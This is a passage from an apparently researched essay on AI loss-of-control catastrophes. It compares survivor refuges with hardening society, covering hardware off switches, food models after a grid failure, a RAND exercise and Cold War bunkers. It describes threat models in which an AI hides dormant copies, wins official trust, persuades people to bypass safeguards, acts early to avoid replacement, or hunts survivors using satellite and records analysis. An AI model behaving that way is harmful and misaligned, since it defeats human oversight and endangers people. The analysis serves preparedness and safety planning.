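Refuges might still have two advantages, isolation and coordination. In a severe food crisis, there might be enough food for some people to survive but not for everyone, and fighting or pressure to share equally could leave too little for anybody. A secret refuge could avoid this, though so could an armed group that seized a grain elevator. A refuge could also make coordination easier by having people, skills, food and tools in one place. Turchin and Green give coordination more weight than Beckstead does, and describe refuges as "centers of crystallization" for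 survivors who might otherwise be injured, isolated and doomed. They also think he underestimates pandemics and radioactive contamination, which new technology could make much more likely.

Beckstead also leaves open the possibility that advanced technology arose only because of a rare combination of cultural habits. If so, isolated peoples might survive without ever rebuilding it. A refuge might preserve some of those habits, but he sees no guarantee that it would lead to another industrial civilisation.

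His objection seems right for most disasters in which the survivors can use what is left. It is weaker when they can't trust it.

### When survivors cannot trust their machines

Beckstead's comparison includes everything left standing, but much of it might be unusable if survivors had to worry about the dormant copies that Gruetzemacher describes. A region could have plenty of tractors, telephones and water-plant controllers that nobody dared to switch on. Fields, wells and hand tools would be unaffected, but they would not support a modern population.

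Suppose a region has 10,000 tractors and a refuge has another 10, adding 0.1 percent to the total. But if only 50 of the tractors outside the refuge are old enough to have no electronics that could hide a copy of the AI, the refuge's 10 are a sixth of the tractors that survivors can trust. The refuge's share of people and food would still be tiny.

The equipment in the refuge would also have to be trustworthy. Jebari wants to stock solar cells, digital databases, 3D printing and self-assembling factories, partly because earlier generations have used up the coal and oil that were easy to extract. Much of this equipment runs on software, which an AI might have compromised by tampering with the suppliers before the catastrophe. Hanson's hunters and farmers would not have this problem, but he expects returning to present productivity to take them up to twenty thousand years.

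Compromised networks also make a refuge's ability to coordinate more valuable but harder to share with outsiders. Survivors outside might not know whether a voice on the radio belonged to a person, while people in a refuge could talk face to face. Contacting outsiders to help them, however, might reveal the refuge's location. Turchin and Green see a similar problem after a pandemic, when contact could spread infection. A refuge could therefore safely become a centre for rebuilding only once the AI was no longer active.

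Trusted machines do not have to be in a refuge, though. A workshop in an ordinary town could keep the same tractors and tools off the network, and far more survivors could reach it.

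## The view that hardening society does more than hiding

Some people who plan for loss of control would harden ordinary towns instead of building bunkers. Most people will be alive when such a crisis begins, and their survival will depend on food, water, power and medicine. Hardening might also help end the crisis. If a country could survive a drastic shutdown of its networks or power, its leaders could order one early enough that it might still stop the AI.

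### Keeping control recoverable

Gruetzemacher makes the fullest case for this view and distinguishes two forms of resilience. One is meant to make regaining control possible, though only with extreme sacrifice, in scenarios where it would otherwise be impossible. Experts would list every condition needed to contain an AI, then engineer each one to hold however capable the AI becomes.

In his first example, robots would stop working unless equipment under human control regularly renewed their cryptographic authorisation. The check would be built into the hardware or firmware so that software could not override it. In his second, large power stations and grids would have a physical off switch that nobody could bypass over a network, and two people would have to prove their identity in person to restart them.

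The reasoning is that humans don't have to outsmart a superintelligence if they can rely on physical and mathematical limits that it can't get around. An AI that could not forge the robots' authorisation would have to trick or persuade somebody into issuing it, and the attempt might fail or expose the AI. Gruetzemacher concedes that further safeguards against persuasion would be needed. He also assumes in his examples that systems now considered secure would hold against a superintelligence, and he does not know which organisation could manage such a large project.

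### Making a shutdown survivable

The other form of resilience reduces the harm from humanity's own emergency measures. These range from disconnecting particular data centres to shutting down power and production across whole countries, which could disrupt food, water and medicine for billions of people. Gruetzemacher suggests leaders should take a measure only when the damage from the AI is at least comparable to the damage from the measure. Under that rule, leaders could order a shutdown sooner if society were prepared enough that fewer people would die from it.

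A simple calculation shows the size of the effect. Suppose that an AI will cause a loss L with probability p unless leaders order a shutdown, that the shutdown would certainly prevent this, and that it would itself cause a loss C. It is then worth ordering if

p > C/L

In an example with invented figures, the AI would kill 8 billion people if it were left running, and the shutdown needed to stop it would kill 400 million. Leaders should then order the shutdown once the probability that the AI would cause those deaths passes 5 percent. If stored food and backup power cut the deaths from the shutdown to 40 million, the threshold falls to 0.5 percent. The evidence would probably be weak early in a crisis, so the lower threshold could determine whether leaders acted in time.

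It would also produce more false alarms, and a needless shutdown that killed 40 million people would be one of the worst disasters in history. Gruetzemacher wants very strong evidence and authorization at the highest political level before anyone takes the most severe measures. But he admits that such evidence may not come quickly, so waiting for it could use up much of the time that preparation had gained. The argument about leaders applies only to a hostile AI. For accidental loss of control, he prefers automatic circuit breakers, like the rules that halt stock trading when prices plunge.

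Recovery depends on how thoroughly people can remove the AI, including any dormant copies. The surest way would be to replace the old networks and computers completely, but Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would do this unless the damage had come close to ending civilisation. He thinks rebuilding could begin while the AI was contained but still present, though it would be harder. He would judge a recovery partly by its speed and partly by whether people could still change course afterwards, so restoring the power supply while leaving a few people in charge of everything would not be enough.

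The longer people can live without power or networks, the longer engineers can search for what is left of the AI. Food supplies will probably limit how long people can manage.

### Harvests without electricity or fuel

Gruetzemacher says food is probably the "lowest hanging fruit", because researchers have already studied how to feed people after other catastrophes. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) uses a model to estimate what would happen to harvests of wheat, corn, rice and soybeans if the world's electricity grids failed. These four crops supply 57 percent of the calories people eat.

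The model compares yields on today's farmland with the inputs used there:

ln(expected yield) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

The x terms stand for nitrogen, pesticides, irrigation, machinery, climate and soil, and the b terms measure how much each one matters. Because the terms add up on a logarithmic scale, losing an input multiplies the yield by a fixed fraction. Two losses that would each cut the yield by 30 percent together leave 49 percent of it.

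In the model, electric irrigation pumps stop in the first year after the failure, and fertiliser and pesticide use falls to roughly a tenth of normal. Tractors keep running because the world's above-ground stocks hold about 147 million tonnes of diesel (measured as oil equivalent), and farming uses about 111 million tonnes of oil products a year. From the second year, no fuel, fertiliser or pesticides are left, so cattle pull the ploughs and their manure is the only source of added nitrogen.

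| Crop | Fall in yield, first year | Fall in yield, later years |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Corn | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |

Parts of Central Europe could lose up to 75 percent, because farming there depends heavily on industry, while Africa would lose about 26 percent on average. For comparison, *The Largest Crop Production Shocks* (Jehn, Mulhall and colleagues, 2026) found that global declines of more than 5 percent have been rare since 1961.

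The real losses would probably be larger. Moersdorf and colleagues had no usable data on seeds, and most corn grows from hybrid seed that specialised companies produce. They also assume that people would make enough hand tools, carts and animal-drawn equipment, and that farmers would learn to use them. An earlier estimate, based on pre-industrial yields, was a fall of 60 percent. But hunger would not necessarily rise in proportion, because much of the corn and soybean harvest now feeds animals. The model assumes people would slaughter most of their livestock and eat a mostly vegan diet.

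Moersdorf and colleagues estimate the world's food reserves at four to seven months. A first-year shortfall of about 30 percent equals a little under four months of normal consumption, so the reserves could just about cover it if they reached everyone who needed them, but they could not cover a second year as well.

A deliberate shutdown might also do less damage than the events in the model. Solar storms and nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere can destroy large transformers, which take 12 to 24 months to replace, but a grid that operators have switched off carefully should still work. If power came back within weeks, much of the harvest might survive, depending on the season. If the search for the AI took more than a year, the model's figures for later years would apply.

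### Getting the food to people

In *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) fed the later-year losses into a model of world trade. Most countries lost 25 to 50 percent of their imports of the same four crops. In a nuclear war that blocked sunlight and had a similar effect on wheat yields, most countries lost 50 to 100 percent, because the cold ruined harvests in the main exporting countries. Infrastructure loss hits countries more evenly, so their trading partners stay mostly the same.

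These results rest on an optimistic assumption about how governments would behave. The trade model cuts each country's exports by the same percentage as its harvest. For example, a country might grow 100 tonnes of wheat, eat 70 and export 30. If it loses 40 percent of its harvest, it still exports 18 tonnes in the model, even though the 60 tonnes it has left would not feed its own people. A real government might well ban exports, and Moersdorf and colleagues warn that one ban could set off others. The trade model also leaves out wider disruption to society. Both models start from the loss of the electricity grid, so they are of little use for predicting the effects of a shutdown that cut the networks but left the power on.

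Substitute foods look less useful here than in a nuclear winter. Researchers have studied protein from microbes that live on natural gas or hydrogen, and sugar made from wood, as foods for a world with too little sunlight, but Moersdorf and colleagues point out that most such solutions depend on industry in some way. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) examines the reverse case, in which nobody can grow crops but infrastructure is undamaged, so industry could make food in other ways.

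Without electricity, villages could extract protein from leaves, coastal communities could grow seaweed with basic equipment, and wood gas could power some machines. But research on using these foods and fuels after a grid failure is at an early stage, so Moersdorf and colleagues expect people to rely mainly on older ways of farming. They suggest that countries prepare by making some farms less dependent on fertiliser and pesticides and by planning which crops to grow where. Larger food stocks would also help, but buying them could raise prices and make hunger worse now.

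According to Gruetzemacher, no state has acted on this kind of research. But the research is starting to include AI as a possible cause of catastrophe. Wescombe, García Martínez and colleagues (2025), in *It's time to consider Global Catastrophic Food Failures*, list AI alongside war, volcanoes and pandemics, and call for a new discipline to study such shocks.

### What government plans leave out

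In 2025 RAND published a study of preparedness for loss of control and the results of a crisis exercise. The study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found that governments had no common framework for analysing loss of control and that nobody had set clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. It recommended shared criteria for detection, regular training exercises, and quick, flexible containment measures.

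*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise, which RAND ran four times in 2025 with different participants. Across the four two-hour runs, 50 people played senior members of the National Security Council advising the president. Seventeen of them were current or former US government officials, and the rest were analysts.

The players first learned that a huge cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. It was not clear who was responsible. A week later in the story, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried it out, had spread through systems worldwide and were taking over factories.

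Players in all four runs wanted to shut down infected machines and disconnect vital infrastructure, but they didn't know which systems were most at risk or whether the government could do this. They also wanted to know how the emergency measures would affect society, and the food models are a first step towards answering that. In every run they asked for backup systems for critical infrastructure such as finance, food and health care. One group pointed out that the AI agents would probably have compromised the phone networks needed to coordinate any of this.

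The exercise is better evidence of what officials don't know than of what would work. Nobody tested whether the backups would have helped, and the players could only guess at the motives of an AI that never communicated with them. Still, players with quite different backgrounds found similar gaps.

Later government measures fill few of those gaps. China's written plans go furthest. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that the country's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines from September 2025 set out four phases of response, ending with recovery and reconstruction. A separate governance framework, updated the same month, made preventing loss of control one of its principles. But the guidelines are for companies that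 provide generative AI, and Zhang and colleagues find that China's current rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems.

The United States has concentrated on security and reporting. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) noted that the US National Preparedness Report did not mention risks from AI, and called for plans and regular drills. According to the law firm Spencer Fane, an executive order of June 2026 told agencies to harden government systems and created a voluntary review of advanced models before release. California requires developers to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But The Future Society, an AI policy organisation, points out that "reporting is not response", and that no federal plan covers what happens once an AI system crosses a dangerous threshold. Open Forum's *Australia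 needs an AI crisis plan* makes a similar complaint.

AI companies are also planning for a crisis. Curi (2026) reports in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that their executives expect a large incident, most likely a cyberattack, that cuts off financial services, the internet or even power and water. Their planning focuses on educating members of Congress before the political reaction. One bipartisan bill would require a kill switch on advanced AI, though experts doubt that anyone could turn off every system.

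### Who holds the switches

Most of these measures assume that humans still control the infrastructure in an emergency. An off switch is useless if the people guarding it answer to the AI, and a government can't ration grain if the AI runs its communications. Gruetzemacher accepts that a sophisticated AI might have spread to consumer devices that authorities can't easily reach. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI gains significant resources before anyone detects it. In *AI 2027*, the AI has the government's trust long before it attacks, so nobody would want to use the off switch while it still worked.

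The reply is that people would build these protections beforehand, to make it harder for an AI to reach that position. Some AIs might also act before they were ready. Gruetzemacher suggests that a system expecting its developers to replace it soon might take large risks. Physical switches and offline backups would be most useful against an AI that lacked full control. Like refuges, they would help much less against an AI that waited until it was ready. The protections would also have to be widespread, because an AI shut out of one country's robots and power stations could use another's.

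Some kinds of hardening need no central control. Saved seed, a hand pump or a local grain store would help a village whether the government or an AI had cut the power. They would not stop an AI from attacking the village, but they would keep working if the national systems failed or an AI took them over. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that the same institutions and infrastructure may support both prevention and recovery, so an AI that captured them could defeat both at once. This is a good reason to keep some supplies and equipment independent of the national systems.

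## What Cold War bunkers and civil defence show

The Cold War was the largest trial of preparing to survive a catastrophe. The United States spent billions of dollars on bunkers for its leaders and tried to keep one of them secret, while Switzerland built shelters for almost its whole population. No nuclear war followed, so nobody knows how well people would have survived in them, but both countries gained decades of experience in building, stocking and maintaining them.

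### Where American leaders would have gone

Continuity of government refers to the plans and sites intended to keep a state's leadership working after an attack. In May 1992, the Los Angeles Times article *Congress Has Cold-War Era Hidden Bunker* listed four American sites. Mount Weather, inside the Blue Ridge Mountains of Virginia, was for the president, the cabinet and the Supreme Court. Raven Rock, also called Site R, was a communications centre and a spare command post in case an attack destroyed the Pentagon. Staff inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado watched for incoming attacks. Congress would have gone to a bunker at the Greenbrier, a luxury hotel in West Virginia.

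Much about these sites is still classified, and Beckstead cites a report that even members of Congress can't get full details of the plans. Reliable figures exist mainly for Cheyenne Mountain and the Greenbrier.

Cheyenne Mountain is the stronger of the two. Workers dug out 693,000 tons of granite to make room for 15 buildings, according to the fact sheet *Cheyenne Mountain Complex* (2013) from NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command. The complex cost $142.4 million and began operating in 1966. U.S. Space Force's *Beyond the Blast Doors* describes its blast valves, springs and air filters. The city of Colorado Springs normally supplies its power, with six diesel generators as a backup, according to the Military Communications and Electronics Museum's *Pinetree Line Miscellaneous*. Its water comes from inside the mountain.

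Builders finished the $14 million Greenbrier bunker in October 1962, days before the Cuban missile crisis became public. The National Museum of Nuclear Science and History's *Greenbrier Bunker* (2018) describes 18 dormitories of 60 beds each, a hospital and enough food to keep 1,000 people for 60 days. The bunker could withstand a nuclear explosion 15 to 30 miles away but not a direct hit. The museum puts it 720 feet underground, which seems inconsistent with other accounts. Fritz Bugas, the bunker's last superintendent, describes 25 to nearly 100 feet of earth above the entrance tunnel in PBS's *Interview with Paul Fritz Bugas*, and the Federation of American Scientists puts the bunker 20 feet down.

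The bunker's tanks held enough diesel for 40 to 45 days. It had food for 60 days, or for six months according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2018), so the fuel would have run out first if the mains power failed.

### Hiding a bunker under a hotel

The bunker could not survive a direct hit, so its safety depended on the Soviet Union not knowing where to aim. To keep it secret, the builders dug it while the hotel was adding a new wing, which explained the noise and the 50,000 tons of concrete. Congress would have met in parts of the hotel that guests used every day. For 30 years, trade associations held conventions in an exhibition hall and two auditoriums, one with about 440 seats for the House and one with about 130 for the Senate. A decorative screen and wallpaper covered the hinges of the blast door that would have sealed these rooms. According to American Heritage's *Mr. Smith Goes Underground*,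 staff could tell curious guests that the hinges were an "expansion joint".

The hotel also openly marked the exhibition hall as a fallout shelter, which gave people a harmless explanation for some of what they saw, but not everyone believed it. One construction worker later said that "a fool would have known", and a contractor asked what the hotel planned to exhibit in a hall with 110 urinals.

Between 12 and 15 government employees maintained the bunker while posing as staff of Forsythe Associates, a company that looked after the hotel's televisions. They spent 15 to 20 percent of their time actually doing that work. Supplies usually arrived in the middle of the night, and the staff also ran the generators then because people were less likely to notice the smoke. In BackStory's *Hotel Atomic*, the historian Garrett Graff says that a new hotel executive in the early 1980s, who did not know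 about the bunker, went through the staff list and wondered why the hotel had about four times as many audiovisual technicians as it needed.

Secrecy also made the bunker hard to test. In winter, when the hotel was nearly empty, Bugas would seal up to 150 people inside for drills of 12 to 16 hours. Longer drills would have disrupted the hotel and made people suspicious, so the bunker, which was stocked for 60 days, apparently never had a test lasting a full day.

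### How the secret came out

The bunker stayed secret from the American public for more than 30 years, partly because local people were discreet, as Smithsonian Magazine's *The Town That Kept Its Nuclear Bunker a Secret for Three Decades* recounts. That does not show whether Soviet intelligence knew about it. Some insiders told the journalist Ted Gup that the people running the bunker feared reporters more than they feared the Soviet Union.

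Gup checked in to the hotel in February 1992. He already had sources inside what he called "the Doomsday establishment", who thought the bunker was obsolete. He asked for a room in the new wing, which almost nobody did, and told the hotel's president, Ted Kleisner, that he was writing about a secret government installation underneath it. Kleisner denied it existed. But Gup saw a high-speed shredder in the supposed television repair shop, and Bugas had a shelf of books about nuclear war.

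Bugas and Kleisner wanted to tell Gup the truth and appeal to his patriotism, since he had dropped stories before on national security grounds. The Defense Department refused. Deseret News' *Hotel executive tried to stop story but government wouldn't help* reports that congressional leaders and the president's national security adviser then tried to persuade the Washington Post not to publish.

The exposure happened in 1992, not 1993 as Beckstead writes. The Washington Times ran a short version on Friday 29 May, and congressional leaders confirmed the story that day, explaining that the bunker was a fixed site that a direct nuclear blast would destroy. Richard Gephardt, the House majority leader, called it "a relic of the Cold War", according to Deseret News' *U.S. maintains secret bunker for top officials*. The Post published Gup's full article on Sunday 31 May, and within a day the Speaker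 of the House recommended ending support for the bunker. The government decommissioned it in 1995, and the hotel now runs tours.

Other sites did not have to close when they became known. Gup had written about Mount Weather before he went to the Greenbrier. Cheyenne Mountain appears in an official fact sheet and is still in use. A site built to withstand a heavy attack can keep some of its value after its location becomes public, whereas the Greenbrier lost nearly all of its value in one weekend.

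### Shelter places for everyone in Switzerland

Eisenhower requested the bunker for Congress but was less keen on shelters for the public. In GBH's *Interview with Robert Sprague, 1986* (1986), a member of the Gaither committee recalls that the committee recommended fallout shelters and that the president did not respond as its members wanted. Switzerland, by contrast, has a 1963 law that guarantees every resident, including foreigners and refugees, a shelter place, according to Voice of America's *Switzerland plans revamp of Cold War-era nuclear bunker network*.

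Switzerland now has about 370,000 shelters for just over nine million people. Most are in the basements of houses and blocks of flats. Only about 5,000 are public, according to de Thier's *Switzerland trying to keep nuclear shelters up and running* (2026). Where a municipality has too few places, anyone who builds housing must include a shelter or pay 1,400 francs for each missing place. At that price, places for nine million people would cost about 12.6 billion francs. The Federal Office for Civil Protection reports in *Stratégie globale concernant les ouvrages de protection* (2025) that national coverage is above 100 percent, though some areas still fall short.

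The official requirements for these shelters are more modest than Beckstead's account suggests. They must withstand a blast pressure of about 1 bar, which a 12-megaton bomb would exceed for several kilometres in every direction, whereas Beckstead repeats a claim that they must withstand such an explosion 700 metres away. According to the Federal Office for Civil Protection's *Shelters for the population*, the law requires only bunk beds and dry toilets, and the government advises households to keep a week's food and nine litres of water per person. Beckstead reports that the shelters hold four and a half months of food. People could stay inside for weeks if necessary, but current plans assume repeated stays of a few hours to a few days.

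In peacetime, Swiss people use their shelters as storerooms, wine cellars and party rooms. Some shelters house migrants, Schmitz (2026) reports in *Switzerland is a neutral nation but has more nuclear bunkers than any*. Owners must still be able to clear and equip a shelter within five days.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine has made the Swiss take the network more seriously. Revised rules that took effect in January 2026 extend the duty to build or pay to conversions and extensions of existing buildings. The rules also require cantons to replace ventilation units and filters more than 40 years old. Cantons have five years after an inspection to replace them, but inspections may be ten years apart, so an old filter could stay in place for up to 15 more years. The federal government expects to spend about 220 million francs over 15 years renovating command posts and other civil protection facilities,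 according to its *Mise en œuvre du concept concernant les ouvrages de protection* (2025). By July 2026 the defence department was also reassessing old military bunkers, as reported in Swissinfo's *Army considers bringing Switzerland's disused bunkers back into service* (2026).

Staffing civil defence is harder than building shelters. Swiss civil defence has a target of 72,000 people but had about 60,000 at the start of 2024. The president of its national association warns in Zivilschutz Schweiz's *Werterhalt und Weiterentwicklung* (2026) that the number could fall to about 50,000 by 2030.

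### Where the plans were weak

The American plans depended on people reaching the bunkers in time. The Greenbrier is about five hours from Washington by road or an hour by air, and its staff needed four to eight hours to get it ready. Those delays were reasonable when the threat was Soviet bombers flying over the Arctic, but a ballistic missile arrives in about half an hour. Bugas thought a war would follow days or weeks of rising tension, so Congress could leave early.

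The worse problem with leaving early, according to Gup, was that it would look like preparation for a first strike. He argues that the government did not use the new bunker during the Cuban missile crisis because moving Congress there could have provoked a Soviet attack. Switzerland avoids the long journey because people shelter near home. But its planners now worry about missiles and drones that arrive with little warning while people are at work, and they want simpler shelters in places such as stations, garages and tunnels.

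Many of the people with a place in the bunker might not have gone. Tip O'Neill, a former Speaker of the House, said he "kind of lost interest" in the plan after learning that his wife could not come. Bugas says that later plans made room for 1,400 dependants in an adjoining area, though it is unclear whether or when the work was finished. Only the congressional leadership knew about the bunker, so most members would have learned of it during a crisis, perhaps with only minutes to decide whether to leave their families.

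These bunkers were also unsuited to founding a population. Mount Weather was originally all-male. KUNC's *The Secret Bunker Congress Never Used* (2011) notes that most of the bathrooms at the Greenbrier were for men, and Bugas says the planners assumed that most congressmen were older and had grown children. The planners expected a country to survive outside and wanted someone to govern it, so it is a little unfair to call this a failure. But a government bunker can't simply double as a refuge, even if it has enough beds.

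Staff maintained the Greenbrier bunker better than one might expect. For 30 years they changed the filters, renewed the medicines and reassigned the beds after every election. But the bunker's plans were still based on the long warning times of the 1950s, so it was ready only for a war that came with that much warning.

Cheyenne Mountain shows how expensive it can be to keep a bunker's technology up to date. The Federation of American Scientists' *Cheyenne Mountain Complex* reports that by the mid-1980s, programmes to replace its ageing computers were due to cost almost $2 billion. That is roughly four times what the bunker cost to build, after adjusting for inflation. A refuge full of hand tools would be cheaper to keep up to date, but one with modern medical equipment or 3D printers might have the same problem on a smaller scale.

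### What carries over to AI

Cold War planners designed these sites for explosions and fallout, so they stocked far too little to outlast an AI that could wait. Running on its own power, the Greenbrier bunker would have burned about 1,000 gallons of diesel a day. Ten years would have taken more than 3 million gallons, around 80 times what its tanks held. A refuge could use far less power per person, but bigger stockpiles alone would not be enough if no one knew how long the wait would last.

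Switzerland's approach of building very many shelters also works better against missiles than against an AI. No enemy would use a warhead on each of 370,000 basements, but robots could visit them one by one over several years. The robots would not have to search for them, because Swiss authorities inspect the shelters and plan which residents go where. In a shorter attack, such as Turchin and Green's robot virus, a reinforced basement might be very useful. People could survive the first days there if they had stored food and had enough warning to clear out whatever else they kept in it.

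An AI crisis might give even less warning than a missile attack, or might look like an ordinary cyberattack at first. Gup's objection to evacuating early would also apply, because if officials moved to a bunker when they suspected an AI of planning to seize power, the AI might detect the move and act sooner. Keeping a refuge permanently occupied, as Jebari proposes, would avoid both problems, but no government bunker described here held a population that could rebuild society.

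Communications may be the biggest difference. A continuity-of-government bunker has to be well connected because leaders need to reach the armed forces and the public. Bugas called the Greenbrier's communications area "almost as vital" as its power plant. If a hostile AI had access to the networks, it could use those links to find the people inside, deceive them or give false orders in their name. Disconnecting the bunker would protect them but also stop them from governing.

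The Greenbrier's long secrecy is only partly encouraging. It shows that a few dozen people and a loyal town can keep a secret from the public for decades, even with thousands of convention guests passing through. But the concrete, the urinals and the night deliveries were evidence all along, and nobody outside had put it together. The new executive noticed just by reading a staff list that the hotel had more technicians than it needed. An AI with access to payrolls, fuel orders and building records could look for similar discrepancies at every hotel in the country.

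## Could an inhabited shelter stay hidden from a capable AI?

If a hostile AI is trying to kill survivors and has the means to do so, a refuge has to stay hidden to be of much use. The AI could find it through physical signs, such as heat, exhaust and disturbed ground, or through records left by builders, suppliers and residents. For a shelter built before the catastrophe, the records are probably more dangerous, because an AI could search them without using robots.

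No one seems to have published a test of whether people can hide from an AI. The nearest research is on how inspectors could find secret data centres if governments agreed to limit AI. A large data centre is easier to find than a shelter because it uses far more power, but the same satellites and sensors could be used to search for either.

### Heat and exhaust

People, lights and machines give off heat, and a sealed shelter has to get rid of it. At the Greenbrier's planned rate of diesel use per person, a shelter for 150 people would produce about 250 kilowatts of heat. Growing their food under lamps would add about 900 kilowatts, on the rough assumption that lamps and crops turn 2 percent of the electricity into food energy. Stored food needs almost no power but runs out, so the refuges that could last longest might also give off the most heat.

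Either amount is small by the standards of data centres. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a 10-megawatt data centre needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. At 1 megawatt it can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and at 100 kilowatts it fits in a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive on the outside. Joshua Clymer's program for detecting data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size.

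Those results come from a world with normal economic activity, where a 100-kilowatt building is hard to pick out because so many ordinary businesses use about as much power. The shelter would lose this cover as the AI killed more people. If most people died and the power failed, those businesses would go cold and dark, and the shelter could be one of the few warm spots for miles.

Whether a satellite can detect a small warm spot depends heavily on its resolution. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) gives a thermal resolution of 100 metres for the Landsat 8 satellite and 3.5 metres for HotSat-2, a newer commercial one. A shelter air vent one metre square and 30°C warmer than the ground would raise the average temperature of a 100-metre square by 0.003°C, which is far too little to detect, but it would raise that of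 a 3.5-metre square by about 2.4°C.

An AI could get thermal images from a commercial satellite instead of launching its own. HotSat-2 began routine commercial operations on 29 June 2026, according to SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026). *First light, real insight* (2026), published by the satellite's operator, SatVu, reports that HotSat-2 photographed a Cuban refinery at work two days before the government announced the plant's first products from domestic crude. This does not show that the satellite could find 150 people underground, because a refinery is much hotter than a shelter and cloud often blocks thermal images.

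Builders could also pipe the heat into rock, running groundwater or ice, as Baum and colleagues suggest. Heat takes decades to travel through 50 metres of rock, so the ground above a deep shelter could stay cool for a long time. Water hides heat even better. Teague and colleagues calculate that undersea data centres giving off 150 to 200 megawatts at a depth of 35 metres would usually warm the surface by less than its natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5°C. Those data centres would give off more than a hundred times as much heat as the shelter, even with its lamps on.

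Exhaust is harder to hide. Diesel generators for 150 people would release about 1.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide a day, roughly as much as 120 cars. Satellites probably couldn't distinguish this from background carbon dioxide, but a drone could detect smoke or a hot exhaust pipe. Grid power or a small reactor would avoid the exhaust, but residents would still need fresh air or equipment to clean the air they exhaled.

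### Digging, traffic and signals

A shelter is most visible during construction. Giving each of 150 people 20 square metres of floor would mean digging out about 24,000 tonnes of rock, or 1,200 lorry loads. The builders would need a road for the lorries and somewhere to put the rock. Public images from the Sentinel-2 satellites, with a resolution of 10 metres, can show new roads and cleared land. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, searched images of the county and soon recognised the buildings near a large patch of freshly cleared ground.

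Drone cameras can show details a few centimetres across, enough to reveal tyre tracks or a hatch. A government can keep foreign drones out of its airspace, but an AI that had taken over could fly them there without permission.

Teague and colleagues point out that a cable laid before monitoring starts would be indistinguishable from an ordinary one. A shelter built that early might still be found, even after the grass had grown back, because satellite operators keep their old images. Kitware's *IARPA SMART Project Builds on Construction Detection Mission* (2024) explains that it is easy to follow a known site back through old images, but hard to notice new construction anywhere in the world. Kitware is helping to automate that search for American intelligence agencies, and IARPA's *SMART* describes the aim as analysing past images as well as current ones. An AI with such a tool could look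 for digging that finished years before the AI existed.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that methods for detecting underground data centres may not distinguish them from other underground construction. Treaty inspectors need to make that distinction before they accuse anyone, but an AI that wanted everyone dead could attack every tunnel it saw without knowing what each was for.

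Radio signals are the easiest trace to control. A shelter that only receives them emits very little, though one forgotten phone could reveal it. Vibrations from pumps and fans are harder to suppress. Seismic sensors can detect these vibrations underground, but the sensors have to be near the site, so *How to Catch a GPU* describes them as a way to confirm a suspicion. Sound carries further in water. Teague and colleagues estimate that a floating microphone could hear the electrical hum of a large undersea data centre from 5 to 20 kilometres away, though ships and wind farms hum at the same frequency.

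With enough robots, an AI might also search with ground sensors. If each sensor could detect a shelter from one kilometre away (an invented figure), nearly 50 million would cover all the land on Earth. The factories in *AI 2027* make a million robots a month, and could make enough sensors in about four years at that rate.

### What the builders leave on file

Electricity meter readings could help an AI find a shelter on the public grid. Most commercial buildings use much less power at night, so a steady load around the clock is a clue, although cold stores and telephone exchanges also have steady loads. A private generator avoids the meter but needs fuel, and the fuel orders could be another clue.

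An AI could combine many weak clues of this kind. Suppose a company with no factory bought industrial air filters, phone records show that its drivers kept visiting a disused quarry, and a satellite image from the same year shows freshly dug rock beside the quarry. Each fact would mean little alone, but together they could allow the AI to locate the shelter before it had sent anything to look.

Records have revealed the owners of most AI chips but the locations of far fewer. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch's catalogue of large data centres accounts for only 15 percent of the chips, partly because Epoch did not try to list smaller sites. Knowing who built a refuge might be enough for an AI to find it, since the AI could then follow those people's phones, emails and payments.

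A search for a hidden refuge would probably start with the people who know about it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that intelligence agencies look for covert AI projects by first listing the people and organisations likely to be involved. The equivalent list for refuges would be short, because few people have published designs, asked for funding or hired engineers to build one. The paper also suggests sting operations and anonymous channels for whistleblowers. An AI could similarly pretend to recruit for a new refuge, or offer a reward for information about an existing one.

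Keeping a refuge permanently occupied makes this worse. With Jebari's yearly rotation of 150 residents, about 1,500 people would have lived there after ten years. Each would have unusual pay records and almost no phone activity for a year. Each group's 150 phones would go silent near the same road if residents brought them, or stop moving at about the same time if residents left them at home. Families might also report residents missing. The planners could hide the location from residents by driving them there in windowless vans, but the drivers would still know it.

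404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI as saying that some data centres are so obscure that no news report, rumour or database mentions them. But Epoch works from public information. An AI that had broken into the systems of banks, suppliers and government offices could read their private files about a shelter, even if the builders had destroyed their own copies.

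### How long real sites stayed hidden

Iran's underground uranium enrichment plant at Fordow, near the city of Qom, is one of the best-documented cases. *The Fordow Enrichment Plant, aka Al Ghadir* reports that construction began as early as 2002, based on documents that Israel seized in 2018. The American, British and French leaders revealed the plant on 25 September 2009, but their intelligence agencies had found it some time before. Deccan Herald's *Why Iran confessed to secret nuke site* reports that analysts noticed missiles nearby, wondered what they were protecting and then saw digging in the mountainside.

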